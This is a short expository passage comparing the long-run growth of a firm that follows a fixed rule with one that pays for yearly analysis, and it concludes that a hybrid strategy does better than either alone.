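Suppose that a firm with a fixed rule grows by 10 per cent in years that suit the rule and shrinks by 20 per cent in other years. A second firm works out the best action every year. This analysis is expensive, so the firm grows by only 7 per cent, whatever the conditions. If the two firms start at the same size and every year suits the rule, the first will be four times as large as the second after 50 years. But if more than about one year in 12 is unsuitable, the second will grow faster in the long run.

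Selection thus favours knowing the target when conditions change often enough to make fixed rules fail but remain predictable enough for analysis to succeed. A firm could combine the two approaches by following its rule in ordinary years and paying for analysis only when it saw signs of change. If the signs were free and always correct, it would grow by 10 per cent in most years and 7 per cent in the rest, which is better than a firm that used only one approach.
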